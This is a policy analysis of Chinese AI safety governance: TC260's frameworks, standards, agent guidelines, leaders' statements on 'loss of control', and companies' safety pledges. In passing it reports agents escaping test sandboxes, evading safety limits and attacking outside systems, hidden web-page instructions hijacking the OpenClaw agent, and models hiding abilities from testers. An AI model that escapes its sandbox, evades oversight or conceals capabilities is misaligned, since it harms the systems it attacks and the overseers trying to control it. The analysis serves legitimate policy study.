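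The language of 2.0 had also not spread evenly through the state. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could lead to a loss of control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. The official arms control white paper, covered in the same issue of AI Safety in China, mentioned AI's possible role in making chemical weapons from dual-use materials but left out other ways AI might help people build weapons of mass destruction or attack computer networks. The think tank's ranking predates the break-ins of summer 2026 and may have changed since.

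AI's hacking ability may have alarmed Beijing more than any theory about superintelligence. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report from September 2026, says that Chinese policymakers had focused on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety, but that the hacking ability of the best models was changing their view. A small team of programmers in California had said that it used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program, that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app.

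Framework 3.0 devotes a group of risks to attacks that people carry out with AI. Attackers can now mount complex operations by typing instructions in plain language, while many defences still depend on fixed rules and known samples. Such an attack requires only a capable model and a hostile person, so a government can have good reason to fear it without believing that AI will ever act against people on its own.

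### Written for China or for the world?

If the frameworks are mainly diplomatic documents, TC260 may have written their passages on loss of control to please foreign readers. The passages are better evidence of what its experts believe, and of what standards may follow, if TC260 writes the frameworks mainly for Chinese regulators and companies.

The framework appears to be aimed partly at foreign readers. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standardisation office in China, gives the framework's purpose as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing's 2023 proposal for international AI rules, and promoting consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. TC260 has published all three editions in both Chinese and English. The headline of Lin's English-language article on version 2.0 presented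 it as a guideline for "global collaboration".

Sheehan and Singer weighed such signs for Framework 2.0 and still concluded that it was mainly for readers in China. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the United Nations General Assembly was to meet a week later, and China presented a vaguer initiative on AI cooperation at the UN instead. The first edition had also led to Chinese standards. The two researchers thought China hoped to lead by example abroad and was not preparing for any specific international agreement.

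Their conclusion fits 3.0 at least as well. Its preface no longer mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative. According to the official notice, Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("Framework 3.0 released"), TC260 organised the drafting with two technical bodies from the CAC system, research institutes and companies. In a longer Chinese text of Wen's interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (华侨网, 2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), Wen calls the framework a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, likewise lists the first edition as applying mainly to the private sector.

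Version 3.0 still has international aims and calls for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, to play a full part in safety governance. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that this organisation would represent China and its allies abroad while the CAC kept to its domestic system. If that prediction is right, TC260 has less need to write for foreign readers.

Shortly before Framework 3.0 came out, the CAC drew attention to loss of control and to the biological risks of AI. Concordia AI's newsletter reported this on 10 September 2026 under the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", in an issue that also covered signals ahead of talks with the United States. Two weeks later, the AI Safety in China issue on Framework 3.0 discussed what the document revealed ahead of Xi's meeting with Donald Trump. A regulator with a summit approaching has reason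 to show that it shares the other side's concerns. But TC260 issues its framework every September, so the date of 3.0 is little evidence of its purpose. The CAC's statement is harder to interpret, because it could have been meant to prepare the public for the framework, the Americans for the talks, or both.

The content gives better clues to TC260's motives. The complaint about export controls and the call for international consensus on agents read like foreign policy, but the passage on open-source models does not. In it, TC260 admits that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of such models, and that nobody can repair every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit their safety rules. Still, the admission about open models is awkward for China, whose companies are winning foreign users with them, and TC260 could have left it out if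 it wanted only to make a good impression abroad.

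## Which standards and rules oblige developers to keep control

If TC260 writes mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, some of its guidance should eventually become binding on companies, and some has. Labels on AI-generated content are now compulsory, and the industry ministry wants phones with built-in agents tested before they can join a network. But as of December 2026, none of China's main AI rules required a developer to stop training a model or withhold it because of what it could do.

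### From framework to standard

TC260's January 2025 draft list of standards for implementing Framework 1.0 has 24 entries, some finished and some not yet begun. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), standards on the misuse of AI in cyberattacks already existed or were in development. Subjects for future work included loss of control, alignment, agents and "guardrails" (the technical limits that developers put around a model). One proposed standard, an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", was meant to address loss of control, but Concordia could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

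On 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0, TC260 issued a guide to AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the guide covers harmful or illegal content, leaks or corruption of data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Companies rank each incident on four levels, based on the importance of the services and data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security ranks at the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data ranks one level below. The company should then contain the damage, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model, and report significant incidents to regulators.

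Concordia found no reference to loss of control in the guide, which would handle such a case badly. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company fits none of the three categories well, because the cyberattacks it lists are mostly attacks on AI systems. If someone catches the agent before it does damage, the incident scores low on all three measures, even though such a near miss may be the best warning anyone gets. Still, a company that has practised suspending its service will be better prepared for any emergency.

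The planned standard on risk grading could matter more than the emergency guide. In April 2026, AI Safety in China listed the classification and grading of AI applications first among the committee's priorities for the year. The frameworks already grade systems partly by their intelligence, and if the drafters tied that factor to test results, China would have something close to a capability threshold. But the word "applications" suggests that they may grade systems mostly by use.

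WG9, the AI safety working group that TC260 announced on 20 March 2026, now handles this work. It took over AI safety from a group that also dealt with quantum computing. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write the voluntary framework of yellow and red lines. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating IT security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

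Zhou is therefore well placed to bring the laboratory's thresholds into national standards, but there is little sign of that yet. The other priorities for 2026 were agents, guardrails, human-like companion services, data protection and a way to assess how mature a company's safety work is. When WG9 met at Zhou's laboratory in July, it was preparing to seek public comment on AI safety standards for six fields of use, according to a news post on Sina.

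Rules and standards for agents have moved fastest, mainly because of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The national emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. AI Safety in China reported that TC260 proposed eight new standards in a report on agents that spring, six of them for the next one to two years. On 1 July the committee released a practice guideline on assessing, deploying, operating and retiring agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

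In February 2026 CAICT added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and companies choose whether to take part.

### How labelling became binding

A Chinese national standard whose number begins with "GB" is mandatory. One that begins with "GB/T" is only recommended, though a regulation can still make companies follow it. Labelling is the clearest case of AI guidance becoming a mandatory standard, and it took about two years:

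- On 10 January 2023, CAC-led rules on deepfakes came into force and required providers to label synthetic content that might mislead the public.
- In August 2023, TC260 published a voluntary guide on how to label the output of generative AI. The new rules on generative AI services, in force from 15 August, repeated the duty to label.
- On 14 September 2024, the CAC released draft labelling measures, and a draft mandatory standard came out alongside them.
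- On 14 March 2025, the CAC and three other bodies published the final measures. The standard, GB 45438-2025, gives the technical details.
- On 1 September 2025, both took effect. Providers must now add labels that people can see or hear, and put hidden ones in a file's metadata.

The duty to label came before TC260's guide, however, and the guide only explained how to carry it out. For loss of control, no regulation requires that a model accept shutdown or reveal its abilities to evaluators, so a standard on how to test for these things would have no legal duty behind it.

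Labels are also easy to check, because an inspector can open a file and look for the metadata. A shutdown test is less reliable, since a model may pass only because it detected the test. Labelling also helps the state police information, which Sheehan and Singer consider the main purpose of China's binding AI rules.

By contrast, regulators weakened the requirement for human takeover of AI companions. A December 2025 draft would have required "manual take-over" in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking of suicide, meaning that a member of staff would step into the conversation. The final regulation, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026, instead requires providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China had expected the drafters to remove requirements that companies would struggle to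 meet at scale. Manual takeover would require a service with millions of users to keep many staff on call.

### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on agents. The guidelines are "Implementation Opinions", a type of document that Chinese ministries use to set policy for officials and industry, and which ranks below a law or regulation. The safety provisions contain no fines. The nearest thing to a penalty is a voluntary credit-rating scheme that could mark companies down for conduct such as hiding defects.

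The guidelines are also meant to get agents into use. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) counts 19 types of application that the government wants to encourage. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) links the guidelines to a national target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and similar products by 2027.

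The guidelines do not define "operational loss of control". In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), the phrase ends a list of risks that also includes poisoned data, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. In that context, it most naturally means that a running agent has stopped behaving as its operators intend, whether through a fault or an attack. The CAC's own explanation uses a slightly different term, "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控), and attributes the risk to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. This description could cover an agent that resists its operators. Neither text mentions self-replication or threats to human survival, which Framework 2.0 had covered eight months earlier.

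The Chinese text of the guidelines, which the newsletter Sinocism prints beside an English translation, calls for developing tools that improve the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. It doesn't specify who must build the tools or how good they have to be, and it comes in a chapter on strengthening the industry's technical foundations. Reuters reported that the guidelines *require* developers to improve these four abilities, which is stronger than the original wording.

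Even so, the four abilities form a sensible sequence. Suppose an agent starts deleting a company's files. Monitoring software detects the unusual commands, and a person or a program narrows the agent's permissions. If that fails, the system cuts the agent off, and engineers restore the files from a backup. The 2019 takeover clause covered only the middle of this process. Adding recovery is useful for ordinary accidents, but the damage may be impossible to undo after a loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it.

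The guidelines divide decisions into those only the user may take, those an agent may take once the user authorises them, and those it may take alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them. The authorities have not yet specified which decisions belong in each group. Geopolitechs asks where payments, file deletions, loan approvals and the control of industrial equipment would go.

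If an agent pays a bill by itself and the user objects an hour later, the user can get the money back only if the bank allows a refund. For users to have the final say in practice, they have to decide before the agent does anything that is hard to reverse. Giving users the final say may also fail to protect other people, since a criminal who runs an agent has the final say over it too.

The strongest provision covers sensitive sectors and key industries. The CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide where companies in these fields may use agents, and may require products to be registered, tested and recalled. For entertainment and office work, companies mostly assess themselves. The recall power comes close to a duty to stop, but it depends on where an agent is used rather than on what it can do. A very capable general-purpose agent sold for office work could therefore face lighter supervision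 than a simple one in a hospital.

Geopolitechs offers one explanation for this approach. Many Chinese experts think Americans who fear runaway agents assume the agents have "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", when people can cap an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. This argument is good for a well-run system but weaker when an agent can get permissions that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face two months after the guidelines came out.

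### Rules with a test attached

Two later measures give parts of the guidelines more force. In July 2026 the national standards authority approved work on a mandatory standard for agents that serve the public. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) ("World's first mandatory national standard on agent safety formally approved as a project"), from a telecoms newspaper, says the standard will turn red lines into technical requirements that inspectors can test and give regulators a legal basis for deciding which products may enter the market. The CAC is responsible for the standard, and state-owned China Mobile leads the drafting with two technical bodies.

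The newspaper lists four threats behind the standard: leaks, out-of-control permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent. The last two could include an agent that evades its overseers, if the drafters write a test for that. But the July decision only started the drafting, and a standard for public products may never apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

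The second measure is an industry ministry notice of 6 November 2026 on phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. According to National Business Daily, these devices must pass checks on how the agent works with the hardware as part of the tests for a network licence. Manufacturers must also have the device assessed for fraud risks, keep it consistent with the version that passed, report major changes to the ministry, and have those changes tested. Xinhua reports that over-the-air upgrades need a plan reviewed by experts. Economic Information Daily quotes the ministry's aim as AI that people use, that serves people and that people control (为人所控).

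The notice binds manufacturers because they need the licence. It also refers to standards that were only months old. Zhao (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* ("Seven national standards on agent interconnection released"), reported in June that new standards covered identity codes for agents and a way to trace what they do. By November the ministry was telling companies to give each agent on a device a unique code with reference to those standards. An identity code helps investigators find out which agent caused a problem, but it will not stop the agent. The checks also apply to the customer's product, while the model behind it may run in a data centre.

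### Laws, ethics reviews and exports

China revised its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding Article 20 on AI. Under the article, the state supports AI research, data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI points out that the article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and creates no new obligations for developers. The article gives regulators a reason to write rules on loss of control but contains no such rules.

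The ethics-review measures of April 2026 require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. The draft had limited this to institutions "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. Because reviewers must consider controllability, these measures are the most likely of the rules to catch a dangerous project early. But they set no capability level at which reviewers must reject a project. CAICT and another standards body still have to work out how reviewers should assess risk, and a company's own committee may find it hard to reject the company's most important model.

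A general AI law could fill the gap. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised to speed up both "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation") notes that China still had no national law specifically on AI. The State Council's legislative plan for the year had also called for faster progress, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

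The scholars' drafts of such a law differ in how much they cover control. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of foundation models and agents to monitor and prevent catastrophes that might result from technical loss of control. A much shorter draft from Nanjing University classifies some systems as high-risk partly because of abilities, such as automated decision-making and spreading across borders, that might cause systemic harm. Neither proposal is official. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified law for now, one because conditions were "not ripe" and the other because a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology.

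The October 2026 export proposal concerns a different kind of control, the state's control over where technology goes. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The list includes 23 AI technologies. The rules were only a proposal, although the headline of Chan Ho-Him's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) implies that they were already in force.

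AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets customers use a model on the developer's own servers. This distinction could reflect safety concerns, because a developer can monitor a model on its own servers and switch it off, but commercial and strategic motives explain it just as well, and the same model could keep running in China without any new safeguard. It is unclear whether the draft would treat publishing a model's weights online as deployment abroad.

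### Legal force compared

The clearest duty to stop in China's AI rules concerns illegal content. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers such content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model (for instance, by further training), and report to the authorities. Chinese regulators can evidently impose this kind of duty, but they have not yet done so for models that deceive their evaluators or refuse to shut down.

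| Text | Binding? | Who enforces it | Capability threshold or duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (August 2023) | Yes, for services to the public | CAC and other regulators | No threshold; duty to stop illegal content |
| Labelling measures and standard (September 2025) | Yes | CAC and three other bodies | Neither |
| Emergency-response guide (September 2025) | No | Nobody; companies apply it themselves | No threshold; suspending a service is one suggested response |
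| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (October 2025) | Yes, but with no new duties for developers | Nothing to enforce against developers | Neither |
| Ethics-review measures (April 2026) | Yes | Industry ministry and nine other institutions | No threshold; projects must wait for review |
| AI companion rules (April 2026) | Yes, from 15 July 2026 | CAC and four other agencies | No threshold; duty to intervene when a user is in danger |
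| Agent guidelines (May 2026) | No, policy guidance | CAC and sector regulators, through other rules | No threshold; recalls possible in sensitive sectors |
| Mandatory agent standard (drafting approved July 2026) | Not until finished and in force | CAC responsible for the standard | Not yet settled |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No | Nobody, though regulators may use it as a yardstick | Risk grades, but no binding threshold or duty |
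| Export catalogue revision (October 2026) | Not yet, a draft | Commerce and science ministries | Limits transfers abroad, not operation in China |
| Notice on devices with agents (November 2026) | Yes, for device makers | Industry ministry | No capability threshold; devices need to pass tests for a licence |
| General AI law | Does not exist yet | Nobody | Scholars' drafts only |

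## What China's leaders mean by human control and how high they rank it

Chinese regulators are unlikely to order a company to stop training a model unless the Party leadership wants them to have that power. Since 2024 the leaders have described AI's dangers in increasing detail, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly of preventing "loss of control". They haven't defined the term or said who should be in control, so the best evidence of what they mean is how their wording changed and how officials have explained it since.

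### The wording by date

| Date | Occasion | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum of the Central Committee | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" (人工智能安全监管制度) |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | Technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) |
| January 2026 | Politburo session on future industries | "Technological loss of control" (技术失控) |
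| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) and preventing loss of control (防范失控) |

The demand for human control predates everything in the table. The 2021 ethical norms included it, and Premier Li Qiang called human control a red line at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, China's leaders also began to say what might go wrong and what the state should do about it.

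The Third Plenum's decision in July 2024 called for oversight of AI but did not specify what the overseers should look for. Its official English translation used "safety", where translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security", and a Party study guide said that safety must not be sacrificed for development. But the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that for years, leaders who asked for "controllable" AI had seemed to mean national security and sovereign control more than the technical safety of the systems. The plenum's call for oversight could have meant the same.

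In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi's main concern was China's strength in the field. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) puts superiority in AI and better domestic chips and software at the top of its summary. But Xi also referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the government had never used about AI before, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. He asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and repeated that wording in January and July 2026. TC260 then used it in Framework 3.0.

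The formula comes from disaster management, which fits the plenum's decision to group AI safety with biosecurity and natural disasters. Flood officials monitor rivers, warn the public and send help. The formula doesn't explicitly include testing a model before release, though a regulator could call that monitoring.

The session of 30 January 2026 covered future industries, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and AI-driven robots. The full text of Xi's speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026) ("Planning ahead for and developing future industries"), asks officials to respond in advance to new kinds of risk and names "technological loss of control" first. The phrase could apply to a fusion reactor as well as to an AI model. The official summary issued the next day mentioned only "related risks" (相关风险), although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* reported on 2 February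 that state media had referred to AI "loss of control" after the session. The full text was online by June.

On 17 July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech, officially published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He made four points, of which the first was openness and innovation and the second was control. He said AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" (人类的可信工具) and countries should take its inherent and derivative risks seriously. He added laws to the formula of monitoring, warning and response, and said the purpose of all four was to keep AI always under human control. In the same paragraph he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others.

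Near the end of the Chinese text, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures to prevent loss of control. The official English version, "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", weakens the link between speed and urgency. Xi thus accepted that rapid progress makes control harder, but he asked for faster safeguards rather than slower progress.

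### Why specialists noticed

Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's forum, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Chinese leaders had long asked for "controllable" technology, but here Xi referred directly to "loss of control" (失控).

Xi may have used the term "loss of control" about AI in private before July 2026, since outsiders had seen only summaries of his most detailed earlier remarks on AI. The January summary did not mention technological loss of control, but such summaries can omit it even when he has said it. The summary of the July speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept "always under human control" but dropped the sentence on preventing loss of control. By July, he was at least willing to use the term in front of foreign heads of state.

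Leaders had also begun to give safety more attention. Xiaomeng Lu notes in the same forum that it used to come at the bottom of their remarks on AI, or receive "a dutiful nod" in a list with other topics. Xi had also dwelt on the subject on 8 July, when he told China's scientists that AI's "double-edged sword" (双刃剑) effect was increasingly evident. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". A leading AI safety researcher joked in Shanghai that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me", as Paul Triolo recalls in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

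Arcesati was less sure that Xi and the safety researchers meant the same thing. Arcesati thought "loss of control" probably referred to AI systems misbehaving in general, which is broader than misalignment, and that the word "inherent" was only a hint that Xi was worried about misalignment in particular.

Official commentators on the speech did little to support that hint. A Xinhua commentary published on 20 July, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability"), explained inherent and derivative risks as problems of technology ethics, data security and regulation. In December Zhang gave hallucinations, data misuse and deepfakes as examples of inherent and application risks. Solving all of these problems would not necessarily stop a model from hiding its abilities from testers.

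The CAC gave a better sign of concern about the models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, told reporters that an "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) had emerged. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("Cyberspace administration: AI currently faces five kinds of safety risk") reports that Wang cited recent incidents at several large technology companies in which agents got around sandboxes during safety tests, evaded safety limits and attacked real external systems.

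This is much closer to what the International AI Safety Report calls active loss of control. But Wang did not explain why the agents behaved this way. An engineer could respond by building a stronger sandbox, while an alignment researcher would also want to know what in the training made the model try to leave. The CAC is plainly worried about AI systems that break out of their limits, but Xi has not publicly discussed what makes them do it, so Arcesati's doubt is still reasonable in his case.

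### Whose control?

Xi's formula puts AI under the control of "humankind" (人类) but does not specify which people should have the power to stop a system or overrule its decisions. Two essays published within two months of each other suggest very different concerns.

The *Qiushi* essay that Arcesati seems to have had in mind is by Wen Ping, a pen name used for commentary. Arcesati dates it to the day before Xi's speech of 17 July, but *Qiushi* put it online on 15 July. Wen argues that technology should remain a "tool" (工具), the word Xi used in the speech. Wen draws on Marx, who saw a machine as human ability in the form of an object, and writes that such an object must not be "alienated" (异化) into a power over people. This supports the Marxist reading of "robot alienation", which the 2017 planners left undefined.

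Wen argues against people who think algorithms can and should run business, society and institutions. Wen fears the loss of human "subjectivity" (主体性), people's capacity to think, choose and act for themselves. Someone who sees personal growth as a set of parameters, or friendship as a ratio of input to output, has lost some of that capacity even if every machine works as intended. Wen's remedies include laws, ethics reviews and accountability for companies.

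Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was much more concerned with enemies. His essay appeared in the CAC's own magazine on 13 September, and Caixin reported that it was about carrying out the national security reforms in China's new five-year plan. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's minister of state security: AI brings six major risks and challenges") sets out his list:

1. Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes and fake accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare".
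2. Cyberattacks: models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheaper to find and exploit software flaws.
3. Espionage: foreign agencies use AI to gather data, Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign products, and outsiders can take over agents such as OpenClaw.
4. Technological monopoly: some countries use export controls and closed models to hold others back.
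5. Social governance: algorithms are opaque, and it is unclear who is responsible for automated decisions.
6. War: armed forces use AI to find targets and make decisions faster.

Chen puts political security first, but he habitually starts there. His April 2026 list of threats to China in general began with foreign-backed subversion, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). China Daily reported a September 2025 list of cybersecurity risks that began with political infiltration. The order probably reflects his ministry's job more than anything specific to AI.

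None of the six headings is about AI escaping control, even though Chen was writing two months after Xi's speech and twelve days after Wang Lihong's warning. The fifth heading comes closest, but under most of the others the danger is people successfully using AI against China.

These cases also show that Xi cannot have meant only political control. A foreign agency that floods Chinese social media with deepfakes, for example, has its AI entirely under human control. Xi mentioned preventing abuse and malicious use separately, just before he asked that AI always remain under human control. If the request for human control adds anything, it must cover systems that nobody controls, people who have surrendered their judgment to machines, or both.

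Inside China, though, the authority to keep AI under control would still rest with the Party. Xi's January speech calls for stronger "centralised and unified leadership" (集中统一领导) by the Party centre over the governance of future industries, in the same paragraph that mentions technological loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, the legal scholar Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, similarly proposed in late 2025 giving the State Council legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, citing scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival.

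Officials could support a law giving the State Council this power, as Zhou proposes, because they fear an AI might become impossible to stop, because they want the Party to have the last word on important technologies, or for both reasons. Outsiders would struggle to tell these motives apart until someone used the power. Zhou wants strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. The leaders have not adopted the proposal.

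### The medium-to-low ranking

A 58-page report that CAICT published on 24 November 2025 sets out which AI risks deserve the most effort, which neither Xi's speech nor Chen's essay does. The report's four authors came from CAICT, the AIIA and the ministries of industry and public security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, so their ranking probably reflects more than one institution's thinking.

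They ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, according to AI Safety in China. They gave high priority to severe risks that already appear in current systems and are likely to occur. They gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are common but do relatively little harm. They rated self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence "medium-low" because, although the harm would be very severe, they thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.

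This method can undervalue rare disasters. Suppose a data leak is certain to happen this year, while a loss-of-control disaster has one chance in a thousand but would do a million times as much harm. The disaster's expected harm is then a thousand times greater, yet the leak could still rank higher. In CAICT's defence, it is hard to build and test safeguards for systems that don't exist yet, and CAICT did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It was also familiar with the alignment problem, listing "alignment resistance" as a frontier risk and "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) among unknown risks.

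CAICT's tests show that at the time it took people misusing AI more seriously than models pursuing goals of their own. It examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. Non-experts who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.

CAICT's judgment about likelihood now looks out of date, at least for the milder forms of loss of control. In February 2026, CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark. Since then, agents have broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, and the CAC has said that the risk has "emerged" (显现). By CAICT's own method, a risk that already occurs in current systems should rank higher. But people regained control after those incidents, so the incidents don't show that AI is likely to escape permanently, which is the disaster CAICT rated very severe.

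It is harder to judge whether the leaders now rank human control higher than before. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, gave the lecture at the Politburo's January session, two months after the think tank's report, but it is unclear from the official summary whether he discussed loss of control. In September, Wang Lihong listed loss of control second among five risks, after basic technical weaknesses such as unreliable output and before agents, misuse and foreign "technological hegemony". Wang did not say whether the list was in order of importance.

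Observers in Shanghai that July found that the regulators' daily concerns had changed less. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing with colleagues, reports that people close to the regulators described "safety" in practice as security and control of information. Loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Graylin's contacts spoke before Wang's warning, but Chen's September list fits their account better than the warning does. Most likely, loss of control rose during 2026 from a distant possibility to a recognised danger, while political content and cyberattacks remained more urgent for most officials.

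### The pull of adoption

The AI+ programme (人工智能+) sets adoption targets for agents and new smart devices of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China's leaders have announced no comparable target for control, such as the share of frontier models that must pass an independent shutdown test by a certain year.

Graylin reports that the regional leaders who carry out policy are assessed on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation and social stability. An AI accident that angered the public would hurt a mayor's record on stability, but a near miss inside a laboratory probably would not, even if it was a much better warning of a future catastrophe.

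The emphasis on using AI also comes from China's top leaders. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, noted that "application-orientation" had moved into the title and opening paragraph of the official summary of the April 2025 session. By mid-2026, according to Chen, Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users and processed over 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day. Chen cited these figures when discussing political security, because a larger audience lets a hostile campaign reach more people.

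Adoption on this scale worsens some of the problems the leaders want to control. If nine in ten people or businesses use agents, many more systems will have permission to spend money, change files or contact other agents. Wen's fear also becomes more realistic, because people may stop using their own judgment when an agent is always available to decide for them. But people will not trust an agent that deletes their work, so the ministries promoting adoption also have reason to want reliable controls.

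The targets conflict less with limits on the most powerful models. ChinaTalk read the 2025 emphasis on application as a sign that the leaders cared more about spreading existing technology than about inventing new technology. China could probably reach the 70 per cent target with cheap, dependable models well behind the frontier, even if it delayed the riskiest training runs. Rivalry with the United States is a stronger reason than the targets not to delay those runs. According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, Xi acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies at the same session and called for more effort to overcome them.

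For ordinary agents, the conflict is between human control and cost or convenience. Requiring a person to approve every payment or deletion would improve control but make agents slower and less attractive. The drafters of the mandatory agent standard will have to make such choices, as regulators did when they dropped manual takeover from the rules on AI companions.

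## What Chinese companies promised and what they have done

No Chinese rule yet requires a developer to stop work on a dangerous model, so the decision rests largely with the companies. In December 2024, seventeen of them signed the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments, seven months after sixteen companies from around the world signed the Seoul commitments. The two pledges are similar in many ways, but only the Seoul signatories promised to give up a model whose risks they could not contain. For the next year and a half, Chinese companies published little about their models' dangerous abilities. Between August and December 2026, several of them delayed a release, reduced a model's hacking abilities or brought in outside testers.

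### The two pledges, clause by clause

The companies at Seoul agreed to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable, test their models against that threshold and add safeguards where needed. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy it. They also agreed to publish their plans for doing this by the Paris summit of February 2025.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) address many of the same topics under six headings. Both pledges include red-teaming, deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

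| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AIIA commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external testers look for severe and novel threats | Experts test models before release or update |
| Transparency | Publish capabilities, limits and safety plans, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk | Publish safety measures, capabilities, limits and potential risks |
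| Security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure, and prepare for incidents |
| Open source | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
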